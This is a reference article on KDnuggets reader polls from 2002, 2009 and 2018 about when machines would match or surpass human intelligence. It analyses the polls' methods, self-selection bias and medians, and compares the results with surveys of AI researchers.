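# KDnuggets reader polls on when human-level AI will arrive

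## KDnuggets and how its reader polls worked

KDnuggets is a website and newsletter for people who find patterns in data and build predictive models from them, work known as data mining in the early 2000s and data science from the 2010s. Its founder, the computer scientist Gregory Piatetsky-Shapiro, polled its readers for more than twenty years, and three of those polls were about machines reaching or passing human intelligence. In March 2002, readers voted on a date in KDnuggets' *When will robots be smarter than humans* (2002). In the summer of 2009, KDnuggets' *Singularity* (2009) asked whether machines would ever become smarter than people and, if so, whether that would be good, bad or beyond anyone's control. In January 2018, KDnuggets (2018) published a poll on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, meaning a machine that could perform any intellectual task a human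 being can. The polls are of interest mainly because many of the voters built predictive models for a living, but the voters were volunteers, which limits what anyone can conclude from the totals.

### The site and its editor

Piatetsky-Shapiro came to data mining from databases. He wrote his 1984 doctoral thesis at New York University on a self-organizing database system, then joined GTE Labs, the research arm of a telephone company. In his retirement essay, KDnuggets' *Personal History and Nuggets of Experience* (2021), he recalled finding a pattern in a database that let him speed up a query by a factor of 100,000, and wondering whether software could find such patterns on its own. His managers saw no point in the idea, and one told him that SQL, the standard language for querying databases, had already solved the problem. Statisticians looked down on "data mining" as a way of turning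 up coincidences. He chose the name "knowledge discovery in databases" (KDD) instead, and in 1989 organised a workshop on it at an AI conference in Detroit. It was the best-attended workshop there, and GTE approved his project. The essay also mentions his love of science-fiction stories about robots, which may help explain why a data-mining newsletter polled its readers about them.

The newsletter started as a way for people at these workshops to keep in touch between meetings. On July 20, 1993, Piatetsky-Shapiro emailed the first issue of *Knowledge Discovery Nuggets* to about 50 researchers. A website followed in 1994, and he moved the site to its own address in February 1997, when he left GTE for a start-up. He edited KDnuggets unpaid, often after 10 pm, until late 1999, when the start-up cut his salary and he tried running some advertisements. According to a profile by INFORMS, a professional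 society for operations research and analytics, KDnuggets became an ad-supported site in May 2001, when he left the collapsing company that had bought the start-up. He also did consulting work for some years.

In 2009, KDnuggets' audience had stalled at around 30,000 visitors a month and was shrinking, so Piatetsky-Shapiro began publishing new articles daily that November. INFORMS reports that the site had more than 770,000 unique visitors in all of 2013. By 2021 it had over 800,000 a month and more than 70,000 email subscribers. The AGI poll therefore reached a much larger audience than the 2009 poll, and probably a less experienced one, since Piatetsky-Shapiro wrote that growth had brought more tutorials for beginners.

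Piatetsky-Shapiro was the editor of KDnuggets for all three polls on human-level AI. In an announcement that KDnuggets dates to November 30, 2021, he said that his colleague Matthew Mayo would take over at the end of December. *Matthew Mayo*, the biography on Mayo's website, dates the change to January 2022, and a KDnuggets interview for the site's thirtieth anniversary also puts the retirement in 2022.

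### How a poll ran

A poll was normally one question with a fixed list of answers, and any visitor to the site could vote. Polls stayed open for about two weeks. According to the KDnuggets index for 2002, the robots poll ran from March 4 to March 19, and most others that year ran about as long. A short newsletter item announced each new question. In *New Poll*, the item for the robots poll, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2002) invited comments for and against. KDnuggets posted readers' comments under the results, and a later issue of the newsletter carried a brief write-up, sometimes with the editor's own view. In a note after the robots result, the editor disagreed with some of his readers (KDnuggets, 2002).

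The polls usually asked a single question, but in January 2005 *New Poll* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2005) asked for income and region together to calculate average incomes by region. By the 2010s the write-ups had grown into short articles that often split the answers by region, and occasionally by job or experience.

Two features of the procedure could have affected the results. First, readers could see the count while voting was still open. On the second day of the robots poll, a reader left a comment quoting the share that one answer had so far. Later voters could have followed earlier ones or reacted against them, and the final totals don't show whether they did. Second, the editor wrote the list of answers. When KDnuggets' *Data Mining Tools Used Poll* (2009) left out the statistics package SPSS, Karl Rexer, who ran a rival survey, pointed out in the comments that more data miners had reported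 using SPSS than any other tool in his 2008 results. A forecast poll can have the same problem, because a voter whose view is not listed has to pick the nearest answer or not vote.

Few KDnuggets polls asked about the future of AI. The yearly indexes list 16 polls for 2000 (KDnuggets), 21 for 2001 (KDnuggets), 24 for 2002 and 25 for 2006 (KDnuggets). Most of those 86 polls were about data miners' work, including their tools, salaries, database sizes and conferences. Some were about the US presidential election, junk email or belief in God. Only one, the robots poll, asked when machines would overtake people. The most similar were a 2000 poll about email viruses evolving into "intelligent entities" and a 2006 poll on whether computers make better decisions than humans. The KDnuggets list for 2014 to 2021 has much the same mix, with about half a dozen polls on the future of AI, automation or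 the demand for data scientists. Nobody designed the three main polls as a series, and each had its own wording and answer choices.

### Who read the site, and who voted

KDnuggets regularly polled its readers about their occupations. In KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2009), from the issue just before the one that announced the Singularity poll, 47% called themselves data miners or analysts, 17% researchers and teachers, 15% students and 14% managers. The figures were similar the year before in KDnuggets' *Your main role in relation to data mining*, with 46% analysts or practitioners and 21% researchers and teachers among 189 votes. Piatetsky-Shapiro's *Poll results* (2002) reported a poll of about 300 readers, taken two months after the robots question, in which 12% were academic researchers and 11% business consultants. So these were mostly people who applied statistical and machine-learning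 methods to data, and as far as one can tell, few of them did research on AI itself.

Those figures all describe voters, who were a small and unrepresentative part of the readership. The best evidence comes from a December 2000 poll that asked visitors where they lived. Only 293 of the roughly 18,000 unique visitors during the poll voted, or 1.6%. In *KDnuggets Regional Poll*, Piatetsky-Shapiro (2000) divided each region's share of the votes by its share of the newsletter's subscribers and called the result a "participation" index. A value of 2 means that a region cast twice as many votes as expected from its share of subscribers.

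| Region | Share of voters | Share of subscribers | Participation index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| USA/Canada | 38% | 58–65% | 0.6 |
| West Europe | 27% | 19% | 1.4 |
| Asia | 15% | 7% | 2.1 |
| Latin America | 8% | 2.7% | 3.2 |
| East Europe | 5% | 2.5% | 1.9 |
| Australia/NZ | 3% | 2% | 1.5 |
| Africa/Middle East/other | 4% | 1.6% | 2.5 |

He admitted that the measure was unscientific. It compares website voters with newsletter subscribers, and part of the gap could reflect a more international audience on the website. Students were also overrepresented, making up about a quarter of the more than 400 answers in a poll reported in *KDnuggets Poll Results* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2001) but under 10% of subscribers. Three years later, he still noted that students answered polls at a higher rate. If students or Asian readers expect human-level AI sooner than others do, a poll that overrepresents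 them will give too early a date, however many people answer.

### Bins, medians and margins of error

Voters in polls like the AGI one chose an answer bin, one of a few fixed ranges such as "21–50 years", rather than writing down a year. The usual summary is the median answer, which is the bin containing the middle vote when all votes are ordered from the soonest bin to "never".

Take an invented poll with 100 votes, of which 30 go to "10 years or less", 40 to "11–30 years", 10 to "more than 30 years" and 20 to "never". The first bin holds voters 1 to 30 and the next holds voters 31 to 70, so the middle of the line falls in "11–30 years". That is the median answer, and it is vague, because the middle voter might have had 12 years in mind or 29. An interpolated median narrows it down by assuming that the votes inside the median bin are spread evenly across it:

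interpolated median = L + w × (N/2 − B) / m

Here L is the point where the median bin begins, w is its width in years, N is the number of votes, B is the number of votes in earlier bins, and m is the number in the median bin. With the invented figures, this gives 10 + 20 × (50 − 30)/40, or 20 years.

The even spread is only an assumption, and a doubtful one if people tend to think in round numbers. The median also depends on whether "never" votes are counted. Dropping those 20 voters leaves 80, and the same formula then gives 15 years instead of 20. "Don't know" answers can't be ordered by date, so they have to be removed before the counting starts. The method also needs dates, and the 2009 poll offered none, so it has no median.

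People often attach a margin of error to figures like these. For a share near 50% in a random sample of 1,200, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,200), or about 2.8 percentage points. This means that if many such samples were drawn from the whole readership, about 95 in 100 would give a share within 2.8 points of the true one. The robots poll, with 361 votes, would have a margin of 5.2 points, and the 2009 poll, with 144 votes, would have a margin of 8.2 points.

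The margin-of-error formula covers only random sampling error and requires that every reader had the same chance of being sampled. KDnuggets didn't draw a sample; readers chose whether to vote. Suppose that 20,000 of the site's 40,000 readers expect human-level AI soon and 20,000 don't, but the topic excites the first group more, so 4.5% of them vote compared with 1.5% of the second. The poll then collects 900 votes for "soon" and 300 against. It reports 75% for "soon", with a nominal margin of about 2.5 points, although only 50% of readers hold that view. If ten times as many readers voted at the same rates, the margin would shrink to under a point, but the poll would still report 75%. These rates are made up, and nobody knows the real ones for the AI polls, but the participation figures from 2000 show that differences of this size between groups of readers are quite possible.

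According to the data-mining blog Abbott Analytics (2007), the polls were uncontrolled and open to bias but still reflected the interests of "the KDNuggets crowd". That seems about right for the AI polls too, though they reflected only the readers who chose to vote.

### Repeat and organised voting

Besides self-selection, KDnuggets had trouble with people who tried to push a result, mostly in its annual poll on data-mining software, where a high ranking was good publicity for a vendor. KDnuggets' editor wrote in *Poll Results* (2006) that this poll always caused controversy because vendors were "much more energetic than others in getting extra votes". He deleted obvious duplicates and called the poll unscientific. The 2007 and 2008 editions asked voters to confirm by email. After the 2008 poll, KDnuggets' *Data Mining Software* (2008) reported that the stronger checks had removed some of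 the bias, "but probably not all".

One symptom was the number of voters who ticked only one product. In the 2009 software poll, 25 of the 31 votes for KXEN, a commercial package, came from such voters, compared with 2 of the 51 for the free language R. Most data miners use several tools, so the editor left these votes out when he compared one year with the next. He also removed votes from vendors. In 2012 he removed over 100 "unnatural" votes, more than one in ten, which left 798, according to KDnuggets' *Analytics, Data mining, Big Data software used* (2012). That poll already used email verification.

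KDnuggets allowed people to ask others to vote in its polls. In 2013, for example, a user named Tapan wrote "We want SAS to be well represented!" on a forum for users of SAS, a statistics package. KDnuggets did object in 2014, when one vendor built a web page that could only register a vote for its own software, as its *What Analytics, Data Mining, Data Science software/tools you used in the past* (2014) recorded. Under the policy announced with the 2018 software poll, vendors could ask their users to vote but could not use bots or direct links to a vote for one tool. KDnuggets (2018) again required an email check, and promised to remove irregular votes and publish the anonymised voting log so that others could look for any that remained.

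The polls on human-level AI gave vendors little reason to interfere, since no product's ranking depended on the answer. But KDnuggets reported no email check and no deleted votes in its results for any of the three. Someone could have voted twice, or shared the link on a forum of like-minded enthusiasts, without being caught. There is too little evidence to guess whether this happened, but the smallest poll, in 2009, was the most exposed because 15 such votes would have made up a tenth of its total.

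## The polls of 2002 to 2011: whether machines would become smarter than people

A new book prompted the first poll. On March 4, 2002, Piatetsky-Shapiro told subscribers that Rodney Brooks, the director of the AI Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had argued that robots could surpass human intellect in the near future. He asked readers to vote on when that would happen, "if ever".

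### The robots poll of March 2002

The question on the site was "When will robots be smarter than humans?" KDnuggets counted 361 votes:

| Answer | Share | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 25 years | 12% | 44 |
| In 50 years | 14% | 50 |
| In 100 years | 13% | 47 |
| In 1000 years or more | 7% | 25 |
| Never | 49% | 176 |
| Don't know | 5% | 19 |

"Never" got slightly more votes than the four dated answers put together, 176 against 166. Without the 19 "don't know" votes, the median answer is "never", but it would have been "in 1000 years or more" if six people had switched from "never" to any of the dates. Among the 166 voters who gave a date, the median was "in 50 years", or 2052. KDnuggets readers were therefore split: about half of the voters thought robots would never overtake people, and most of the others expected it within a century.

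The list of answers didn't fit some views. KDnuggets didn't say whether "in 25 years" meant within 25 years or about 25 years from then. There was nothing between 100 and 1000, so a voter who expected smarter robots in 300 years had to choose a number that was far too low or far too high. Karl Brazier commented that he wanted to vote for "already", which wasn't an option. The 25 years end in March 2027, so in December 2026 the 44 people who chose the earliest date still had a few months left to be proved right.

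KDnuggets did not define "robots" or "smarter". The newsletter's headline used "surpass" to compare robots with humans, while the editor's note under the poll used "rival or surpass human intellect", which is an easier standard because a rival only has to be about as good. Gabor Melli took the question to be about mechanical robots, which he considered far removed from data mining, while Jules Gilbert wrote about computer programs.

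On March 5, Gilbert quoted the running count, with "never" at 40%. Ten days later another reader put it at half, close to the final 49%. People who voted after Gilbert's comment must have chosen "never" more often than earlier voters. For example, if 100 people had voted when Gilbert commented, about 52% of the later voters chose "never". The difference could be due to chance, a different group of people voting later, or some effect of seeing the count.

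### The readers' arguments

Twelve readers left comments. Kosmas Karadimitriou made the most explicit case for an early date. He imagined a scale of "smartness" that covers everything to do with the mind, including creativity and values, on which humans score 1,000,000 and robots score 3. If robots gain one point a year, they need about a million years to catch up. He treated this as equivalent to "never", since people would probably destroy themselves first. If robots improve exponentially, he wrote, they need only 20 to 30 years.

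He didn't show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. If the robots' score doubles every d years, then

years to catch up = d × log₂(1,000,000 / 3) ≈ 18.3 × d

The score must therefore double every 13 to 20 months for robots to catch up in 20 to 30 years. The starting score makes little difference. Robots that started at 0.03 instead of 3 would need fewer than seven extra doublings, which adds 7 to 11 years at those rates. But if the score doubled only once a decade, robots that started at 3 would need more than 180 years to catch up.

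So the result depends almost entirely on the doubling time, for which Karadimitriou offered only the general claim that technology advances exponentially. He referred readers to the website of Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer known for predicting a "singularity", a point after which machine intelligence grows explosively. Nobody had measured whether creativity or values in machines were doubling. Still, the example shows how two people could agree that the robots of 2002 were feeble, yet one could vote for "never" and the other for "in 25 years".

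A faster doubling time would not have changed Gilbert's mind. He agreed that programs already beat people in limited ways. He thought programs could eventually be as wise as a lawyer choosing a strategy for a difficult case, or as learned as a physician choosing a therapy. He also thought they could build AI systems able to improve themselves. But he didn't think they could have "real wisdom", by which he meant having values, choosing one future over another and deciding to be honorable. Only people could have that, he wrote, as "creatures made by a God who loves us". Someone like Gilbert could therefore vote "never" and still accept that machines might do most skilled work. If KDnuggets had asked him about intellectual tasks, as it asked readers in the 2018 poll, he might well have given a date. It is unknown how many of the other 175 "never" voters reasoned similarly.

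Jeremy Tucker also doubted that robots would ever cope with human nature, because they lacked "emotional IQ", though he wondered what would become of doctors, lawyers, managers and truck drivers if they did. Tim Ellis thought that robots could know only what people had told them, although KDnuggets covers software that finds patterns nobody has told it about. J Cheng reasoned that superior robots would build still better ones until they had solved "the whole universe", and was doubtful because he or she didn't believe anyone could ever solve it.

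Brazier and Adel Atawy replied to this kind of objection with an argument about the brain. Brazier thought human values were products of neurons and chemical and electrical signals, so he saw no reason in principle why values couldn't emerge in a robot. Atawy described the brain as memory, adaptive wiring and gates, all of which engineers could model. If they are right, "never" is the wrong answer unless people stop trying, but their argument is no help in choosing between 25 years and 1,000. Brazier also counted humans as a kind of robot, and so concluded that robots had already overtaken people.

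Jim Krueger's comment probably explains the spread of votes best. He wrote that "smartness" has many dimensions, and that robots were already ahead on some, would soon be ahead on others, would take longer on others, and would never catch up on a small percentage. If so, voters who agreed about the technology could still choose "already", "in 50 years" or "never", depending on how many dimensions they thought machines had to lead on. Krueger also asked whether the comparison was with one person or with people collectively, which the poll didn't specify. A reader called Robin added that a person working with a machine would usually be better than either alone.

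### Melli's KDD Cup test

In the usual Turing test, a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. Melli proposed a "more tangible" version for his own field, asking when a data-mining system would win the KDD Cup, the annual data-mining competition. The system would have to read the data and a description of the task, then return an answer that could be checked objectively, before a deadline. Melli added that the task should come from a recent KDD Cup, so that the target stayed fixed. It should also be written in a structured, machine-readable language, and the time limit should be realistic, so not a year.

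He guessed that "the human capitulation could occur within the decade", depending on how much research went into automating data mining. He said that, as a data miner, he would welcome "the new calculator".

This is a much better forecasting question than the one KDnuggets asked, because the contest's scoring provides a clear test of success, which the word "smarter" could not. It is also much narrower. A program could win and be unable to do anything else, and because the task is written out for it, it doesn't have to work out what the client wants to know, which is a hard part of the job. KDnuggets returned to the automation of data mining in 2015, with a poll on when software would do expert-level data science.

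### The editor's reply

Piatetsky-Shapiro sided with Karadimitriou. In the March 20 write-up, he said that people who answered "never" did not realise how fast research was moving, and he pointed to recent announcements from Sony and Honda and to that month's issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. He thought it inevitable that researchers would "eventually" create robots smarter than humans. He gave no date, so his view fits both the 25-year answer and the 1000-year answer. His argument about the speed of research also doesn't address Gilbert's doubts, which were about other things.

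The editor thought the important question was instead "can we design those smart robots to be responsible to us?" KDnuggets had not asked voters this, but a few had touched on it. Ellis thought that people could always pull the plug. Atawy cheerfully expected that "we will be ruled soon by these things". A reader named Daube predicted, in French, that robots would eradicate the human race, probably starting with the Americans.

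Piatetsky-Shapiro had been too optimistic about machine intelligence before. In May 2000, KDnuggets' *Will Email viruses Evolve into Intelligent Entities* (2000) drew 108 votes, with 52% for "in 5 years", 16% for "in 20 years" and 32% for "never". Piatetsky-Shapiro (2000), the editor, told readers in *KDnuggets Poll* that he had voted with the majority and that the viruses of the day might already count as primitive parasites that used hackers to spread. Email viruses had not become intelligent by 2005. Some of the votes may have been jokes, and the question was worded even more loosely than the robots poll, but the result is a reason not to put much weight on a confident majority of KDnuggets voters or on the editor's agreement with it.

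### The singularity poll of August 2009

The question of control came back seven years later. The KDnuggets newsletter of July 29, 2009 announced a poll headed "Will machines outsmart humans and can we control it?" and linked to a New York Times article published four days earlier (KDnuggets, 2009). *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (Markoff, 2009) reported that a group of computer scientists, who had met in February at Asilomar in California, was debating limits on research that might lead to a loss of human control over computer systems. A photograph on the page *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*, from AAAI, the main American association of AI researchers, shows well-known figures such as Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng. The article was very likely the source of the poll, whose introduction began "Some scientists worry that machines will become smarter than humans".

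Readers had four answers to choose from, given here in shortened form with the final count from KDnuggets:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Machines will never become smarter than humans | 60 | 42% |
| They will, and they will be our friends | 15 | 10% |
| They will, and the danger justifies banning some AI research now | 6 | 4% |
| They will, and nobody can ban AI research worldwide | 63 | 44% |

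KDnuggets called the vote "almost equally split", with about 40% each for the first and last answers. That slightly understates how many voters expected machines to become smarter than humans, since the three answers (out of four) with that outcome got 84 of the 144 votes, or 58%.

None of the answers had a date, so someone who expected smarter machines by 2020 and someone who expected them in the year 3000 would have ticked the same box. The poll is also a poor guide to how worried the voters were, because each answer combined a forecast with an opinion about the consequences or about policy. A reader who expected friendly machines and also thought a ban unworkable could correctly have picked either of two answers. One who feared the machines but thought a ban hopeless belonged with the 44%, and one who wanted safer designs instead of a ban had no answer to pick. The share who saw a danger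 may have been several times larger than the 4% who wanted a ban.

The drop from the 49% who said "never" in 2002 to 42% in the later poll is weak evidence that readers had become more willing to believe machines would be smarter than people. Even if both polls had used random samples of the same sizes, the difference between them would have a margin of error of nearly 10 points, and the drop was 7. Leaving the "don't know" votes out of the 2002 total makes the drop almost 10 points, about the same as the margin. KDnuggets had also replaced "robots" with "machines" and removed the "don't know" option, and different people voted.

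This time only one reader commented. David thought there might one day be a computer smarter than Ray Kurzweil, but not one that defeated all of humanity. He wrote that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, had a single function, whereas adaptive and strategic thinking had taken very long to evolve and would take very long to build. By then, he added, some people might have advanced too. Readers seem to have been interested despite the few votes and comments, since KDnuggets (2009) listed the results among the most viewed items in the August 12 issue.

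### The Watson poll and the years between

In February 2011, KDnuggets asked readers whether Watson, IBM's question-answering computer, would beat two former champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, on the American television quiz *Jeopardy!* KDnuggets' *IBM Watson vs Humans in Jeopardy* (2011), published on February 11, three days before the match began, counted 156 votes, with 94 (60%) for the computer, 50 (32%) for the humans and 12 (8%) not sure. Watson won with $77,147, against $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter, according to IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion*.

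The majority was right, but the question wasn't very hard. When Piatetsky-Shapiro announced the poll, he mentioned that Watson had already beaten human champions in a practice round in January, and that he himself was betting on IBM. Surprisingly, a third of the voters still backed the humans.

The editor wrote that even if Watson lost, it would win soon, because "computers are getting smarter and faster, and humans are not". He then cited Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity, which he explained as "full-fledged AI" in less than 50 years, and the KDnuggets write-up said the match brought this closer. David Ferrucci, who led the project, said the goal was "not to model the human brain" but to build a computer that was better at understanding and interacting in natural language. Watson also mistakenly answered "Toronto" to a clue about US cities. The match was good evidence that computers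 were getting better with language, but much weaker evidence about when they would be able to do everything else.

In August 2006, KDnuggets' *Can Computers Make Better Decisions Than Humans* (2006) asked whether computers mining historical data make better decisions than people relying on intuition. Of 148 voters, 24% said yes, 58% said usually (unless conditions change significantly), and 18% preferred human intuition. The question was about the kind of predictive model that readers already built, so the large majority for the computer doesn't show that they expected human-level AI.

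No other poll on human-level AI appears in the yearly lists for 2003 (KDnuggets), 2006 (KDnuggets) and 2007 (KDnuggets (2007)), or in the newsletter headlines for 2005 (KDnuggets (2005)), 2010 (KDnuggets (2010)) and 2013 (KDnuggets (2013)). These records cover six of the eleven years from 2003 to 2013, and headlines don't mention every poll, so there may have been another. KDnuggets did ask for dates for narrower goals. In November 2006, and again a year later, it asked when someone would reach the 10% improvement needed to win the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict how people would rate films. In KDnuggets' list of polls from 2014 onwards, the first to ask for a date for human-level AI was published in January 2018.

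## The AGI poll published in January 2018

In its next poll on human-level AI, KDnuggets asked readers, "When will AGI (Artificial General Intelligence) be reached?" and defined AGI as matching a human being at any intellectual task. This was an improvement on "smarter than humans" because the machine only had to match people, and voters no longer had to decide whether it needed a body or good values. The standard was still strict, since a machine that failed at one kind of intellectual work would not qualify. KDnuggets didn't specify whether "a human being" meant an average person or the best expert in each subject. It treated the singularity as a separate question and left it out of the poll.

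### Background and commentary

The KDnuggets list of polls dates the results to January 5, 2018. KDnuggets did not report the voting dates, and the list has no separate call for votes for this poll, as it often does for others. One comment printed with the results links to a blog post of December 19, 2017, so readers were probably voting in the second half of December. Piatetsky-Shapiro probably wrote the commentary, although its "we" could include a colleague.

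He had already covered the subject that autumn. KDnuggets lists his article on AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and then beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to 0. In its title, he called the program "The Most Significant Research Advance in AI". In December he interviewed Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by reward), on topics including AGI.

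The introduction to the AGI poll mentioned AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero, which also played chess. It said that computers had matched or overtaken people at image recognition, speech, driving and reading medical scans, and concluded that AGI seemed to be getting closer. The claim about driving went too far. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported that machine-learning researchers did not expect AI to outperform humans at truck driving until 2027. Board games were also weak evidence that AGI was getting closer, because they have fixed rules and a clear winner, unlike most intellectual work. The introduction may have pushed some voters towards an early date if they read it before voting.

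KDnuggets said AGI could cure diseases, provide ample leisure time and eliminate deaths in car accidents. It also mentioned threats to humanity's survival and cited warnings from Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Voters could only choose a date, so the poll doesn't show whether they expected the benefits or the dangers.

KDnuggets selected two comments, both sceptical and both about the singularity, which the poll had excluded. Amit Sheth doubted that anyone reading his tweet would live to see it. A reader called trylks argued that the obstacle was economic, because companies could already buy human-level work from humans through services like Amazon Mechanical Turk. Trylks also argued that nobody was working towards a singularity because no series of cheap, saleable products led to one. This second argument looks weak when applied to AGI, because companies could sell intermediate steps such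 as image and speech recognition. Trylks was glad of the obstacle, believing that a company that owned such a machine would make everyone but its shareholders a slave.

### The votes and the headline

KDnuggets received more than 1,200 votes and published the share for each answer bin, without exact counts:

| Answer | Share | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In 10 years or less | 22.5% | 22.5% |
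| In 11–20 years | 20.1% | 42.6% |
| In 21–50 years | 23.9% | 66.5% |
| In 51–100 years | 14.3% | 80.8% |
| In more than 100 years | 7.5% | 88.3% |
| Never | 11.7% | 100% |

The median answer is "in 21–50 years". By the end of the second bin the running total is 42.6%, so another 7.4 points are needed to reach the middle voter, out of the 23.9 in the third bin. Spreading those votes evenly over the bin's 30 years gives

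interpolated median = 20 + 30 × (50 − 42.6) / 23.9 ≈ 29 years

or about 2047. Even with a random sample of 1,200, the usual margin of 2.8 points would move this estimate by about 3.5 years in either direction. The treatment of "never" makes a bigger difference. Without those voters, the median falls to about 22 years, or 2040.

KDnuggets noted that "in 21–50 years" was also the most common answer, but that is partly because it covers 30 years. It got about 0.8% of the votes per year covered, compared with 2.3% for the first range and 2.0% for the second, so the votes were most concentrated in the first two decades.

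The headline was "Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in less than 50 years, say KDnuggets readers". This fits the votes, since 66.5% of voters chose one of the first three bins, although some may have had exactly 50 years in mind. Another 21.8% expected AGI later, and 11.7% said it would never arrive. The choice of 50 years was somewhat arbitrary, because KDnuggets could have written just as accurately that most voters did not expect AGI within 20 years. Its opening sentence, that AGI "will likely be achieved" in less than 50 years, overstated the result, because the share of voters who expect AGI by a certain date isn't the probability that it will arrive by then.

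### Asia and the other regions

The US and Canada accounted for 33% of voters, Europe 32%, Asia 23%, Latin America 4.4%, Africa and the Middle East 3.9%, and Australia and New Zealand 3.1%. North American and European voters gave similar answers. The median answer was "in 21–50 years" in every region except Asia, where 60% of voters expected AGI within 20 years and the median was 11–20 years.

KDnuggets did not publish a combined figure for the other regions, but the totals imply one. If x is the share of non-Asian voters who chose 20 years or less, then

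0.23 × 60% + 0.77 × x = 42.6%

so x is about 37%. Asian voters were therefore more than one and a half times as likely as the others to choose an early date.

This had a moderate effect on the overall result. In the December 2000 regional poll, Asia's share of the votes was about twice its share of subscribers. If the same was true in 2018, correcting for it by halving the weight of the Asian votes would move the interpolated median from 29 years to about 32. Leaving them out would move it to about 36 years, assuming the other regions gave the 21–50 bin the same share as the whole poll did. Asians would have had to cast about 56% of the votes to bring the overall median into the 11–20 bin.

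### The change since 2002

The 2002 robots poll is the best earlier comparison, because the 2009 poll had no dates. There is no later one to use. The articles that KDnuggets tagged "AGI" up to December 2021 include no second AGI poll, nor do Piatetsky-Shapiro's last posts as editor, as listed by KDnuggets, and none has turned up from the years since. With the answers grouped as closely as the bins allow, the two polls compare as follows:

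| Answer | 2002 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within 50 years | 26.0% | 66.5% |
| 51–100 years ("in 100 years" in 2002) | 13.0% | 14.3% |
| Later ("in 1000 years or more" in 2002) | 6.9% | 7.5% |
| Never | 48.8% | 11.7% |
| Don't know | 5.3% | not offered |

The two rows for dates more than 50 years away hardly changed. Almost all of the difference is that "never" fell by 37 points and "within 50 years" rose by 40. Random sampling error can't explain this, since the margin of error on the fall in "never" would be under 6 points.

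The missing "don't know" option cannot explain the shift towards earlier dates either. If all 19 people who chose it in 2002 had picked a date within 50 years instead, that group's share would have risen only to 31%. The new bins probably mattered more. Three of the six options in 2018 were within 50 years, compared with two of six in 2002, and voters with no firm view may have chosen something near the middle of the list. The 2018 list also gave sceptics an option between "in 51–100 years" and "never", whereas the 2002 list jumped from 100 years to 1,000. But few people chose it, and the combined share for "never" and everything beyond 100 years still fell from 56% to 19%.

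The change of wording could account for a larger part of the drop in "never" votes, since voters like Jules Gilbert, whose objection in 2002 was about wisdom, could have chosen a date in 2018. But the word "any" would have given someone like Jim Krueger, who thought robots would always trail humans on a few dimensions, more reason to vote "never".

A change in readership is the hardest explanation to rule out. The share of voters who said "never" fell from 49% in 2002 to 11.7% in 2018. This could have happened even if readers like the 2002 voters still said "never" at the same rate, provided that they made up only 24% of the 2018 voters and no newer readers said "never". Their actual share may well have been smaller, because KDnuggets had grown so much since 2009. The polls therefore can't show whether anyone changed their mind. A larger share of Asian voters is not enough to explain the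 shift, however, because 37% of voters outside Asia chose 20 years or less in 2018, more than the 26% who chose any date within 50 years in 2002.

The voters who gave a date provide somewhat better evidence of a real change, because the dispute over "never" doesn't affect them. In 2002, 27% of this group chose "in 25 years", the earliest answer available. In 2018, 48% chose 20 years or less. The advances KDnuggets listed are the obvious explanation for why human-level AI seemed closer to the people voting.

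AI specialists had also been sceptical in the 2000s. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports votes from AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College attended by many prominent AI researchers as well as graduate students. Asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% of the 123 voters said "never" and 41% said more than 50 years. So ignorance of the field alone does not explain the large "never" vote among KDnuggets readers in 2002.

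### Researchers' forecasts

KDnuggets wrote that a range of 20 to 50 years was in line with other experts' predictions. Three surveys from the preceding years can be used to check this. All asked about "high-level machine intelligence", but their definitions varied.

Müller and Bostrom emailed four groups in 2012 and 2013: people who had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people who had attended two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most-cited authors in AI. Grace and colleagues surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences in May and June 2016. In early 2017, Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, compared experts in AI and robotics with readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. The table gives the year by which each group saw a 50%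 chance of the milestone:

| Survey | Respondents | Milestone | 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Müller and Bostrom | 170 of 549 people contacted | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| Grace and colleagues | 352 of 1,634 authors contacted | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| Walsh | 200 AI experts | Same as Müller and Bostrom | 2061 |
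| Walsh | 101 robotics experts | Same | 2065 |
| Walsh | 548 non-experts | Same | 2039 |
| KDnuggets | 1,200+ voters | Any intellectual task | About 2047, interpolated from single votes |

Counting from January 2018, a range of 20 to 50 years covers 2038 to 2068. Every date in the table falls within it, including the non-experts', so KDnuggets' comparison was correct but too loose to be informative. The interpolated median, which is more useful, is about 14 years earlier than the AI experts' dates in the two more recent surveys and eight years later than the date from Walsh's non-experts.

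The difference from Grace and colleagues' survey could be due to its milestone, which included physical work and required machines to beat human workers on both quality and cost. That doesn't explain the difference from Walsh's AI experts, who gave 2061 even though their milestone was easier in some ways, since a machine had to do only most professions, and only as well as a typical person. So it seems likely that KDnuggets voters really were more optimistic than AI researchers, though the survey methods also differed.

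Müller and Bostrom's date of 2040 is earlier than the KDnuggets one, but this may not mean that KDnuggets voters were more cautious. In their survey, 72 of the 170 answers came from people who had attended the AGI conferences, and Walsh pointed out that people who choose to work on general intelligence may be predisposed to expect it soon. The most-cited authors gave 2050, as did the Greek researchers. Müller and Bostrom also left "never" answers out of their medians, and doing the same with the KDnuggets votes gives 2040 too.

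Like the KDnuggets voters, Walsh's non-experts were volunteers. They followed a link in an article about a program that had beaten top poker players, and most were educated and fairly young. Walsh offered them fixed dates, from 2025 to "after 2100" and "never", and interpolated between the two nearest dates to find the median, much as in the calculation above. But he asked when the probability would reach 10%, 50% or 90%, while KDnuggets asked each voter for a single answer.

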